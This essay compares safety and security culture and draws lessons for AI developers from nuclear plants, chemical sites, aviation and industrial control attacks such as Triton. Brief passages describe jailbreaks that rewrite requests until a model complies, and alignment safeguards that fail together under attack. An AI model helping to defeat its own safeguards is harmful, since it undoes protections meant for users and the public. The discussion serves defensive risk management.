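# How AI developers add security against misuse and theft to their safety practice

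## Why preventing accidents does not prepare an organisation for attacks

Safety protects against unintended harm, such as accidents, faults and errors, while security protects against intended harm, such as theft, sabotage, intrusion and misuse. Nuclear plants, chemical sites and airlines spent decades developing their safety practice and later had to add much of their defence against deliberate attack to it, especially from 2001 on. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are now going through something similar, on a shorter timetable and with a product that a thief can copy.

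An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set in training and determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, so theft of the weights undoes most of what the developer built around the model to prevent harm. A person can also misuse the model without stealing the weights, by causing harm through ordinary access or by defeating the safeguards. An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who steals, sabotages or helps an outsider do so.

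In nuclear security, a design basis threat is the attacker that a facility must be able to defeat, specified by number of people, skills and equipment. The state usually sets it. *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), which a group of safety experts wrote for the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains that the state presumably has intelligence about threats that plant operators lack. Operators therefore have poor threat visibility, meaning that they can learn little about who is attacking, how often and by what means.

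The terms "safety" and "security" are not used consistently. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under safety. They prefer to distinguish the two by intent, and they use an example to show why each needs different tools. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To detect garbling, she appends a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, and Bob repeats the calculation and compares the results. This works well against noise but not against Eve, who intercepts the message, changes it and calculates a new checksum to match. Improving the checksum would not help, because Eve could calculate the improved version too. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

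### What a safety culture consists of

A safety culture is the set of shared habits by which an organisation notices, reports and corrects hazards. The term dates from the review of the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Staff report errors and close calls, including their own. Investigators look for what in the system let the error happen before they look for a culprit. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists this "blameless" culture among the common practices. A junior pilot may overrule a senior one when safety is at risk. Organisations also share lessons. In the United States, the aviation regulator (FAA) and the space agency NASA both maintain databases of aviation incidents, including near misses. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) credits these databases with a large part in raising aviation's safety standards.

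Near misses matter because they are common and often have the same causes as disasters, differing only in luck. An organisation that collects reports of them can learn every week from events that hurt nobody. Writers on AI have adopted this idea. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals to model the reporting of AI accidents and near misses on nuclear power and aviation, and *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for reporting channels that take staff little effort to use and protected ways to escalate concerns.

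All of this depends on the fact that explaining how an accident happened does not make another one more likely, which safety staff rarely have reason to think about. An airline can tell every other airline exactly how its engine failed without making any engine more likely to fail.

### What security asks for instead

Because attackers read reports, a security culture, the shared habits by which staff take hostile threats seriously and protect access and information, handles knowledge in nearly the opposite way than a safety culture does. According to the IAEA report of 2010, the general rule for safety information at a nuclear plant is transparency, while information about protective measures and weak points should typically stay within a small, select group. The rule for safety information has exceptions too. For example, plant engineers write probabilistic safety analyses, which trace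 the chains of failures that could release radioactivity and estimate how likely each chain is. An attacker could use such an analysis to choose what to break.

Safety practice assumes that colleagues who make mistakes mean well, but security practice has to allow for colleagues who may not, so it adds screening before employment and, for sensitive posts, vetting by the state. The IAEA's *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, which the agency's safety and security advisers wrote jointly in 2023, notes that these checks typically go beyond what safety requires. Security staff also often come from the military or the police, while plant staff often come from engineering and maintenance.

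The contrast between safety and security is easy to overstate, because both can fail for the same organisational reasons. After the attacks of September 2001, the US nuclear regulator (NRC) ordered power plants and other facilities to strengthen their security. In the first years it found several violations in which a weak safety culture had undermined the security programme. The best-known involved security officers sleeping in a "ready room" during their shift. Most of the weaknesses stemmed from poor management oversight, complacency and barriers to raising concerns, which a safety manager would also look for after an accident. In both a safety culture and a security culture, a guard who finds a broken lock is expected to report it, but the two differ on who else should be told.

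### Two barriers and ten routes

A good accident record can be weak evidence that an organisation would withstand an attack, as an invented example shows. Suppose a plant has two barriers between a hazard and the outside world, and each fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both fail together one time in ten thousand (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). Engineers call this layering defence in depth, and nuclear safety and nuclear security both rely on it.

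An attacker facing the same two barriers might defeat the first half the time and find behind it the key to the second. The attack would then succeed half the time, which is 5,000 times the accident figure. The chance that both barriers fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has*. Most of the increase comes from the key, which raises that last number from 0.01 to 1. If the second barrier had stayed independent, the rise in the first barrier's failure rate from 1% to 50% would have been tolerable, because the attacker would get through both only 0.5% of the time.

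Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider how techniques meant to keep AI systems from causing harm might fail together. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail in the same conditions. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many of the failure conditions they examined are common to several techniques. Shared failures can happen by accident, as when a flood disables both a plant's main pump and its spare, but an attacker deliberately looks for ways to cause them. The fact that safeguards have failed independently in the past is therefore weak evidence that they will do so under attack.

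Adding more layers does not always help either. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra guards can make a site less secure for three reasons, which *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) restates. One added element can bring down the whole system (common-mode error), each guard can leave the watching to the others (social shirking), and people who feel well protected can take bigger risks (overcompensation). Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a simple security system supported two of the three. An extra guard could also become an insider threat.

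The second example has ten routes into a building. On nine of them an intruder has a 1% chance of success, and on the tenth 40%. The average is 4.9%, and an intruder who picks a route at random faces exactly that. An intruder who knows the building faces 40%. The two measures also respond quite differently to repairs:

| State of the building | Average over the ten routes | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
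| As described | 4.9% | 40% |
| The nine good routes made perfect | 4.0% | 40% |
| The weak route brought down to 1% | 1.0% | 1% |

A competent safety manager would also fix the weak route if accidents tested all ten routes equally often, but accidents test some routes far less often than others. If chance tests the weak route only once in a million times, it adds four chances in ten million to the total. A manager with a limited budget will sensibly leave it alone, but an attacker will use it every time. The safety manager minimises an expected loss, the sum of *wᵢpᵢ* over all routes, where *pᵢ* is the chance that route *i* gives way when tested and *wᵢ* is how often it is tested. The defender has to minimise the largest *pᵢ*, because the attacker chooses the weights *wᵢ*.

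The same numbers give a rough estimate of how much secrecy helps. Knowing which route is weak raises the intruder's chance of getting in from 4.9% to 40%, but the maintenance crew needs the same knowledge to repair it. An intruder who doesn't know which route is weak but can try all ten unnoticed gets in about 45% of the time (1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.6, if the attempts are independent). Secrecy therefore helps much more where an attempt takes substantial resources or is likely to end in arrest than it does for software, where an intruder can sometimes make thousands of attempts with little effort.

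Reasoning from the worst case has no natural end, because it is always possible to imagine a stronger attacker. A government therefore sets a limit, called the design basis threat, on what an operator must plan for, and anything beyond it is largely the state's responsibility. According to the 2010 IAEA report, security specialists usually work from a defined threat because probabilities are hard to apply to deliberate acts. By 2023, however, the agency's advisers saw some probabilistic methods from safety being used in security too.

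### Whether AI needs one discipline or two

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied this contrast to AI in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. They argue that anyone who manages AI risks should cover both sets of aims explicitly, which matters more to them than how people define the words. They worry that if people use a single term loosely, one set could be overlooked. For example, academics might call for "AI safety" regulation and mean it to include security, while officials who have always kept the two apart write rules about accidents only. Chinese and Russian each have one word for both ideas, which can cause the same confusion between governments.

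Misuse is a clear example. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this works reasonably well on people who ask plainly and accept the refusal. A determined user rewrites the request until the model complies, which is known as a jailbreak. The refusal training may have worked as designed, but someone now has to defend it against attack, which is a security task with its own methods. Early red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, seldom included jailbreaks.

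Qi et al. argue that using one term for both safety and security leads to neglect of security, but part of their evidence is thin. In a 2023 Meta report on one of its Llama models, they counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of which referred to the security of the AI itself. A word count cannot show what the engineers did, and a passage about hostile prompts may never use the word "security". Their example from medical devices is harder to dismiss. Manufacturers already worked under a risk management framework for safety, but cybersecurity gained a firm place in it only after the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 and Congress passed a law in 2022.

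 The device rules carry more weight than the word count, because there a working safety regime existed and security still needed a separate push.

A focus on security can also lead people to neglect accident prevention. Security researchers tend to reject a defence once a single attack beats it, and may thereby discard a measure that is easy to apply and prevents many accidents. Preventing accidents and resisting attacks also sometimes conflict. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on hostile inputs, makes the model harder to fool but can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and people who use one word for both aims may overlook that decision.

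Safety and security do not require two separate departments. In 2023, the IAEA advisers recommended a single integrated culture for nuclear safety and security, but they also judged that merging the two sets of fundamental principles would not be a simple solution.

### The case for treating break-ins like plane crashes

Fiebig (2019), in *Moving Fast and Breaking Things*, argues by contrast that computer security has learned too little from the way accidents are investigated. Most security failures, in his view, repeat old ones. In 2017 intruders took the personal data of more than 143 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw for which a patch already existed. The company said that one employee had forgotten to install it. Fiebig objects, as a crash investigator would, that a sound system would have detected the missing patch and alerted somebody else. The shipping company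 Maersk lost between $200 million and $300 million to the malicious program NotPetya. Maersk could hardly have stopped the initial infection, which probably came through an update to Ukrainian tax software. But the program then spread because Maersk had not divided its network into sections, a precaution familiar since the first computer worm of 1988.

Aviation once repeated its mistakes too. In 1960 two aircraft collided over Brooklyn in conditions that mirrored those of a collision four years earlier. This time the FAA investigated in public, worked out which actions would have prevented the crash, and made them mandatory. By 1989, two planes passing two miles apart prompted the same level of analysis as the 1960 collision. Fiebig wants the same for computers, with public investigations and rules based on their findings. Companies would not be fined for a breach that no existing rule would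 have prevented, and fines for breaking the rules would start low and double for repeat offenders.

How far this answers the argument from intent depends on what share of the harm comes from familiar mistakes. Three well-chosen cases cannot establish that share, and Fiebig sets aside attacks such as the one on the defence contractor Northrop Grumman in 2011, where state-level attackers first broke into a supplier of login tokens through an unknown software flaw. His view seems largely right for a company with ordinary customer records. It also fits the ten routes better than one might expect, since an unpatched server is a 40% route and a public list of past break-ins helps other companies find their own unpatched servers. It fits less well where a capable state wants what the company holds, or where the same flaw is still unfixed at other companies when the report comes out. Fiebig also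 concedes that computer incidents are far more numerous than air accidents and that the harm often falls on people who are not the company's customers. He presents the scheme as a vision that still needs research.

### Where the two get in each other's way

The most common conflict is between secrecy and reporting. A worker who discovers that a door unlocks whenever the power fails has found both a fault and a way for an intruder to get in. Safety practice is to tell every similar plant, while security practice is to tell only the few people who can repair the door. If reports regularly disappear into a restricted file, staff may well conclude that reporting is pointless. Investigators also cannot promise staff little blame while they are still unable to tell a mistake from sabotage.

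Controlling access can also conflict with the need to move quickly, as the 2010 IAEA report shows with examples from nuclear plants. Barriers that delay an intruder can also delay the fire brigade or block an evacuation route. Heavy bunkering makes routine maintenance harder. An attacker could exploit an exit that lets workers leave quickly in an emergency. When a conflict can't be designed away, the report recommends choosing whatever minimises the overall risk to the public. This is sensible, but it requires someone to compare the likelihood of a fire with that of an attack.

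Safety routines depend on frequent evidence, but evidence about attacks is rare. A site with a one in twenty chance each year of a successful attack still has about a 60% chance of going ten years without one (0.95¹⁰). Fiebig remarks that nobody can tell whether an absence of incidents comes from luck or good security. Near misses help less than they do in aviation, because a careful intruder leaves few traces and a failed attempt may never be discovered. Nuclear operators therefore rely on exercises, which can include a team of mock attackers who enter the plant and try to trigger an accident, and on what their government is willing to tell them.

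## After 2001: how nuclear plants, chemical sites and airlines took on security

Nuclear plants had guards, locks and background checks long before the September 2001 attacks. After the attacks, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required plants to revisit employees' background checks periodically. It also raised the design basis threat to include more attackers with more harmful weapons, and set higher standards for training guards.

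Most people at a nuclear plant are not guards, and involving them in security took longer. In 2005 governments wrote security culture into an amendment to the treaty on protecting nuclear material. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Culture* (2008), a guide for governments, set out the basic concepts and stressed that success ultimately depends on individuals, including policy makers and regulators. That is probably true, but it gives workers such as electricians very little guidance on what to do in their own jobs.

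The IAEA's 2010 report on safety and security at power plants dealt more with everyday work. Cutting the power to an area for maintenance may also switch off its surveillance cameras, so the plant needs a substitute, such as an extra guard, before the work starts. Refuelling brings in many contractors, who all need access. The report recommended a single management structure for safety and security at each site, and a procedure to ensure that nobody changes a design, layout or routine without checking the effect on both. Some existing safety engineering also improves security. Designers already duplicate safety systems so that one failure cannot disable them, which means that a saboteur has to damage several targets. The report's safety experts conceded that the IAEA's security guidance was sparse compared with its safety guidance.

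### A locked door, step by step

US law already required plants to check changes in this way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) turned much of what the agency had ordered after the 2001 attacks into permanent rules and added several new ones. Section 73.58, the agency's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (2009), requires a plant to assess whether a change could harm safety or security before making it. This covers physical alterations, new procedures, maintenance and changes in guards' assignments, whether planned or not. If safety and security conflict, the plant must tell the staff concerned and act to offset the harm.

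The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Managing the Safety/Security Interface* (2015) describes one acceptable way to comply, though plants may use their own method instead. In the NRC's version, people familiar with security at the site review proposals from departments such as maintenance, chemistry, fire protection and training. Many of the hazards it lists are mundane, such as a parked trailer that can block a camera's view or slow the guards down, or a new chemical tank next to a guard's fighting position. The NRC's guidance on plant modifications makes an exception for maintenance and for some temporary changes expected to last less than 90 days, but the plant must still deal with their effects on security before the work begins.

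In a hypothetical review, security staff propose a locked steel door, opened by key card, across the corridor to a pump room. The door would delay an intruder, but in one kind of accident an operator has 15 minutes to get from the control room to the pump room, a six-minute walk, and open a valve by hand.

A proposed security change goes through the same work-control system as a new pipe, so operations, fire protection and emergency planning staff see it before installation begins. They use a prepared list of questions to check whether anyone needs to use the route in an emergency, whether it crosses an area into which guards might be shooting, and what the lock does if the card reader fails. Answering the last question takes some arithmetic. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Impact of Locked Doors and Barriers on Plant and Personnel Safety* puts the time an operator needs to fetch tools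 at up to five minutes, and the time to break through a typical plant door at up to six more.

| What happens at the door | Operator reaches the valve after |
|---|---|
| The card works | 6 minutes |
| The reader is dead, but the operator has a key | about 7 minutes |
| The reader is dead and there is no key | up to 17 minutes |

An operator without a key may arrive two minutes too late, so the reviewers have found a conflict that they must resolve before the door is installed. They could choose a lock that releases when the power fails, but then an intruder could open the door by cutting the power, unless a guard went there at once. They could instead fit a mechanical override and give every operator on shift a key, but an insider could copy a key. If they choose the keys, they must also change the emergency plan, inform and train the operators, and set up a way to track the keys. At least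 every 24 months, the plant must also audit how well it handles such conflicts.

A stronger door would not remove the problem, because a door that takes twelve minutes to break instead of six gives the guards six more minutes but also delays a stranded operator by the same amount. Section 73.58 contains no formula for weighing one against the other. It only requires someone to make the decision in advance.

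An accident at the Surry plant in Virginia was similar to the invented case. A feedwater pipe burst, and steam and water soaked a card reader about 50 feet away. Key cards stopped opening doors, and one operator was stuck for a time in a stairwell. Staff opened the control room doors and posted guards there. The plant later installed electric override switches.

NRC staff estimated in 1995 how much danger such failures add. They put the chance that the card readers fail in an accident at 1%, because one of 138 recorded activations of fire protection systems had knocked out an access system. They put the chance that the key override also fails at 1%. In the fastest-moving accident they considered, the operator had a 12% chance of not breaking through in time. The product of these is 1.2 chances in 100,000, and the staff gave the matter a low priority. That seems reasonable for accidents, especially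 as almost every US plant had fitted key overrides by then. But if an intruder has wrecked the reader and stolen the keys, the chance that the operator doesn't get through in time is the full 12%, which is 10,000 times higher.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been studying the safety risks of locked doors since 1982, when it set up a committee to examine whether its security rules might be harming safety. The committee found no clear problem but saw the potential for one. The conflict was therefore familiar well before 2001, and in 2009 plants gained a routine for catching it each time something changed.

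It is harder to say how well the routine works in practice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* recorded no known problems with the guide, but the regulator was judging the wording of its own document. The surrounding rules may also loosen. In June 2026 the commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* proposed to replace many detailed physical security rules with performance targets that plants could meet in their own way. The agency expects the whole package, which also covers drug testing and fatigue, to save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. If plants gain more freedom to choose their own barriers, they will probably have more changes to review.

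### Chemical plants and their own code

The chemical industry's security programme grew out of a safety programme that companies ran themselves. The American Chemistry Council (ACC), the industry's leading US trade association, had six codes of practice under the name Responsible Care, which covered worker health and safety, process safety, distribution, pollution, emergency response and the care of products after sale, but not security. Members assessed themselves and reported the results, and in the 1990s, according to Quality Digest, more than 60% also took part in a voluntary peer review. In 2002 the ACC began to replace this system with certification and adopted a seventh code, on security.

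The Security Code originally had thirteen management practices, which covered sites, computer systems and the transport of chemicals. The American Chemistry Council made it mandatory for all members. According to Industry Today's *Pillars Of Security*, a company had to rank its sites by priority, assess their vulnerabilities, install protection in proportion to the risk, and document all this. An outside party then had to verify the protection. The current version, which the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Security Code* dates to 2021, has ten practices.

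Companies carried out the vulnerability assessments using methods from Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineering organization that works to prevent accidents. Safety methods were useful because a hazard review already contains much of what a security assessment needs, including which dangerous substances a site stores, where they are and how far a release could spread. Its estimates of likelihood are much less useful for security. If a chlorine tank can leak only when two valves are open at once, a security assessor has to ask whether one person could reach both and deliberately open them, what tools that would take, and whether anyone would notice.

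The outside verifiers confirmed that a company had put in place the physical measures that its own assessment called for. This had some value, since companies might otherwise have written plans and not carried them out. But a company whose assessment had missed a weak fence could still pass if it had built everything the assessment listed.

Other evidence for the code comes mostly from the industry. In Security Magazine's *Post-9/11 Chemical Security*, Jack Gerard, president of the American Chemistry Council (ACC), said that members "didn't wait for an act of Congress". He was right about the timing, as the federal chemical security programme, CFATS, came several years later. The ACC then had 133 member manufacturers with about 85% of US production capacity, which left the rest outside the code. The ACC also calls the code a model that governments recognise, and points out that the Department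 of Homeland Security has designated it a "Qualified Anti-Terrorism Technology". The designation is real outside recognition and limits a company's liability after a terrorist attack, but it doesn't show how long a particular site would hold out against an intruder. The code may well have worked, but the public evidence can't settle this, partly because companies tend to keep details of a site's defences secret. Such secrecy caused problems after the 2008 explosion at a Bayer CropScience plant.

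### The cockpit door

Airlines had a simpler task than chemical companies because the 2001 hijackings had shown that cockpits needed a secure door. Euronews' *Germanwings crash* (2016) describes the resulting door as one that nobody outside can open once someone inside has locked it. A crew member outside could enter an emergency code if the pilots were unconscious, but a pilot inside could block the code in case a hijacker had forced the crew to reveal it.

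On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used the cockpit door to keep his captain out. *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016), by the French air accident bureau (BEA), gives the times. The captain left the cockpit at 9:30:24, and 29 seconds later the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. At 9:34:31 the buzzer sounded as someone asked to come back in. A minute later, knocking on the door began and went on for three and a half minutes. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

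The BEA acknowledged that the cockpit door had contributed to the crash but recommended no change to it. According to FlightGlobal, the investigators judged an attack from the cabin to be a greater threat than a pilot who means to crash, and thought it impossible to build a system that protects against both. They instead recommended clearer rules on when doctors may break medical confidentiality, and support for pilots who hide an illness for fear of losing their licence.

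It is hard to check whether the BEA weighed the two threats correctly, because any hijackings the door prevented left no record to compare with the full record of the Germanwings crash. The bureau seems right on the narrower point, because a hijacker with a hostage can use any way in that a locked-out captain can use.

Another option was to keep the door as it was and change who was in the cockpit. Three days after the crash, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, temporarily recommended that airlines keep at least two crew members in the cockpit at all times, one of them a qualified pilot. If one pilot left to use the toilet, a flight attendant would come in. *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016), a position paper from the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objected that nobody had properly assessed the threats and risks, and that the accident was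 extremely rare. The objection also had a security basis, because the measure gives more people access to the cockpit and the extra person could be the attacker, as Sagan had warned about extra guards.

EASA surveyed the effects in early 2016 and softened its advice in July, according to ICAO (2016), the UN's aviation agency. Each airline could now assess the risks and decide for itself. On 18 May 2026, EASA restored the two-person recommendation as the preferred approach in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026). It is still not mandatory, and a national authority may accept an alternative if the airline can document that it is equally safe.

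In 2015 the main concern was a pilot who wanted to crash, but the 2026 bulletin covers at least as much the risk that a pilot collapses while alone behind a door that nobody else can open. It lists four serious events with a single pilot in the cockpit: a Transavia incident in 2012, the loss of a LAM Mozambique aircraft in 2013, the Germanwings crash in 2015, and a Lufthansa incident in 2024. The Dutch Safety Board reported on the Transavia incident in January 2013, so aviation's practice of learning from near misses had already produced a warning about the door, but Europe recommended keeping two people in the cockpit only after the Germanwings crash.

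The new bulletin is also much more specific about the second person's job. That person works the door, keeps away from the controls and knows how to call for help. Only a qualified pilot may sit in a pilot's seat. Senior cabin crew should stay in the cabin, and the door should be open for as short a time as possible. EASA says that experience in countries that require two people, including the United States, China and Japan, has shown no new risks that outweigh the benefit. The bulletin gives no figures to support this.

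### Three protesters at Y-12

Security equipment and procedures only work if people use them. A break-in tested this at the Y-12 site in Tennessee, which stores highly enriched uranium for the US weapons programme. On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got deep into the secure area to protest against nuclear weapons. Thieves or saboteurs would presumably have been better equipped.

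The inspector general of the US Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the site, investigated the breach. The office's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found failures on several levels, including "troubling displays of ineptitude in responding to alarms", failure to maintain critical security equipment, and too much reliance on compensatory measures.

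A compensatory measure is a substitute, such as a patrol in place of a broken camera. Nuclear plants use them routinely, and section 73.58 requires them when safety and security conflict. They suit short jobs, such as an afternoon's maintenance. If the substitute stays for months, people can get used to the broken camera and stop pressing for its repair. A safety manager would recognise this pattern, since it is also how a plant ends up running for years with a faulty valve.

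Officials temporarily suspended nuclear operations at Y-12 and gave the contractor that ran it 30 days to explain why it should keep its contract (Oak Ridge Today, 2012). They also ordered an inspection of the guard force, which included a written test. On 29 August, the day before the test, someone found a copy of it in a patrol vehicle. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) confirmed that the leak included the answers and that many employees, including captains and lieutenants, had received them. According to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012), investigators found no proof that anyone intended to cheat, though they doubted some of what the contractors told them. Even if no one intended to cheat, the guard company had treated the test as something to get through, a month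 after three amateurs had walked past its alarms.

Blame was also handled badly. POGO's *Guard Scapegoated in Y-12 Security Debacle*, by a group that campaigns against government waste and misconduct, argued that the blame had fallen on a single guard, the one who had caught the intruders. POGO is not neutral, but the inspector general's findings partly support its complaint, because they describe failures on several levels, which no single guard could have caused. Colleagues who see this learn that it is dangerous to be present when something goes wrong, which is the lesson that people building a safety culture try hardest to avoid teaching.

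Three years later, Y-12 had spent more than $50 million upgrading its physical security. Yet POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* quotes an August 2015 audit by the inspector general that found the site still lacked the comprehensive method it was supposed to have for managing its security and access systems together. The site evidently found it easier to buy new sensors than to connect them effectively with the people who respond to them.

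### An open valve at Doel

An insider apparently caused the shutdown of Doel 4, a Belgian reactor, on 5 August 2014. The reactor shut down automatically after its steam turbine lost its lubricating oil. The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that someone had opened a valve by hand, without orders. The valve lets staff drain the turbine's 65,000 litres of oil into an emergency tank if there is a fire. The oil drained in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*, which put the repairs at an estimated €30 million.

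The sabotage at Doel 4 was minor as a safety event. The reactor shut itself down, the damage stayed in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and there was no effect on staff, the public or the environment. Industrial Info Resources' *Sabotage Shuts Belgian Nuclear Plant* reports a rating of 1 on the international scale for nuclear events, which runs up to 7. It still succeeded as an attack, because one person with access to a valve took a 1,090-megawatt unit off the grid for four and a half months. Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) reported that the operator, Electrabel, expected to lose about €40 million a month. At that rate, the total loss would be roughly €180 million.

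The saboteur used a safety device, a valve meant to keep burning oil away from the turbine. Staff had to be able to open it quickly, so anyone else who could reach it could too. A lock would have delayed the saboteur but also a crew fighting a fire, the same conflict as with the pump-room door. A review triggered by changes, like the American one, might not have caught the problem, because the valve was already in place. Finding the problem would have required someone to consider what a hostile colleague could do with each piece of existing equipment. The IAEA's 2010 report does recommend reassessing risks periodically, including those from malicious acts.

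Belgium's nuclear regulator concluded within days that the leak "probably resulted from a voluntary manual intervention" (quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, 2014). Electrabel said no outsider had entered the plant but would not say whether an employee was responsible. Investigators focused on terrorism for a time. The inquiry ended after seven years without identifying anyone.

The regulator imposed stricter safety and security measures on all Belgian nuclear plants, as The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations* reported, and Electrabel added cameras among other steps. An investigator who finds a failed part can replace that part everywhere, but at Doel nobody knew who had opened the valve, why, or whether that person still worked there, so the new measures had to apply to everyone. Besides the financial damage, Electrabel's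 *Doel 4* lists psychological and social consequences for employees, who had to keep working with colleagues, one of whom might have opened the valve.

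## From 2010: attacks on safety systems and the case for managing both together

Whoever opened the valve at Doel had to stand next to it, but some attackers could by then damage equipment without being near it. In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

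Process plants had long kept the computers that run pumps and valves on a separate network from the office computers. Ylönen, Tugnoli and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated management of safety and security in Seveso sites*, describe how this separation ended. Business departments wanted live production data, and process safety engineers often wanted it too, because someone who sees a disturbance early can step in sooner. Some of the new links probably prevented accidents, but each also gave outsiders a possible way in. Heikkilä, Nissilä and colleagues (2021), in *Guidelines Integrated Management of Safety and Security Synergies in Seveso plants*, add that the designers of older control systems did not consider cybersecurity because nobody intended to connect the systems to the internet. Automated plants also have fewer operators on site to notice when something is wrong.

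When attackers had to enter a site physically, guards could handle security and engineers could handle safety, with only occasional disagreements, such as whether to lock a door. Once office and plant networks were connected, someone who broke into an office computer could go on to make a pressure vessel burst.

### Triton

Many industrial plants have a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, controllers and valves that shuts the process down when, for example, the pressure passes a limit. It is one of the last barriers before a fire or a toxic release. According to MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), attackers used malware called Triton against the controllers of such a system at a Saudi petrochemical refinery in August 2017. The FBI says Triton was designed to make safety systems stop working or work unsafely.

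Hart Energy reports that earlier accounts identified the plant as Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea coast. A US Department of Justice indictment made public in 2022 accuses a programmer at an institute affiliated with the Russian defence ministry of working with unnamed others to hack the refinery between May and September 2017. The indictment does not name the refinery.

The plant went through two emergency shutdowns but did not explode, according to SecurityWeek's summary of the indictment. Security Affairs' *Triton malware was developed by Iran and used to target Saudi Arabia* quotes the security company FireEye, whose Mandiant unit investigated, as judging with moderate confidence that the attacker was developing the ability to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident. (The later US charges contradict the headline about Iran.) Heikkilä and colleagues repeat a stronger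 press account, in which the attackers wanted an explosion and only a mistake in their code prevented one. FireEye's version seems safer, because the malware is better evidence of what the attackers could do than of when they meant to do it.

Either way, a security failure had compromised a safety barrier. Engineers rate safety controllers by how often they fail when needed, and a highly rated one should fail less than once in a thousand times. That figure accounts for worn parts and faulty circuits, but not for an intruder who reprograms the controller. An intruder who can also reach the ordinary controls can both cause an emergency and block the response to it.

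The first shutdown was the kind of near miss that safety engineers value, but the plant called in investigators to look at its internal systems only after the second, a couple of months later, according to Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack*. Engineers who ask which part failed tend to look for a broken part. A security specialist might have asked who could have changed the controller's program, though that is easy to say in hindsight.

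### What the standards require

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, already covered this kind of attack. Since its second edition in 2016, it has required a security risk assessment of the safety system. The assessment must identify the devices concerned, the threats to them, the weaknesses an attacker could exploit, the likely consequences and any extra protection needed. Plant operators can largely choose their own method.

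A separate series, IEC 62443, deals with the security of industrial control systems in general. A plant that follows it divides its network into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar protection needs, and lets data pass between them only through defined connections, called conduits. The safety controllers would normally have a zone of their own. The plant then sets each zone a target on a scale of four levels:

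| Level | What the zone should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | A sophisticated attacker with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems |
| 4 | A sophisticated attacker with extensive resources and strong motivation |

These levels resemble a design basis threat, except that the plant's owner, not the state, chooses the level. An owner who knows little about the threats to the plant could reasonably choose level 2 for equipment that a military institute is preparing to attack.

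The series also requires a plant to evaluate every impact an attack could have, including on the physical process. Ylönen and colleagues find that the series offers little help in identifying those impacts. Process engineers know much more about them than network specialists do, which is the practical argument for including attacks in the hazard study.

### Adding attacks to a hazard study

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the plant section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to flow, pressure and other variables. For each deviation, the team lists the causes, consequences and safeguards. Ylönen and colleagues point out that these teams concentrate on random faults and human error and usually disregard simultaneous failures, which an attacker can arrange. The guide words also don't prompt the team to consider malice. The simplest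 remedy is to add a physical security expert and a cybersecurity expert to the team.

The same research project developed a more structured version, called PHAROS, in which the team traces how a remote command could lead to damage. In an invented example, a pump fills a vessel and an outlet valve drains it. The team starts with the event to prevent, a burst vessel, and identifies the physical cause, which is too much pressure. It then works out what the components would have to do to create that pressure (the outlet valve closes while the pump keeps running) and which remote commands would make them do it. Finally, it lists the safeguards and separates those that depend on the network, such as an automatic shutdown, from those that don't, such as a spring-loaded relief valve that opens under pressure alone.

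With invented but plausible figures, the two kinds of study give very different pictures of the same vessel:

| Layer | Ordinary faults | Attacker who controls the network |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet valve closes | Once in 10 years | Attacker closes it |
| Alarm brings no response | 1 in 10 | Attacker silences it |
| Automatic shutdown fails | 1 in 100 | Attacker disables it |
| Relief valve fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
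| Vessel bursts | Once in a million years | 1 in 100 attacks |

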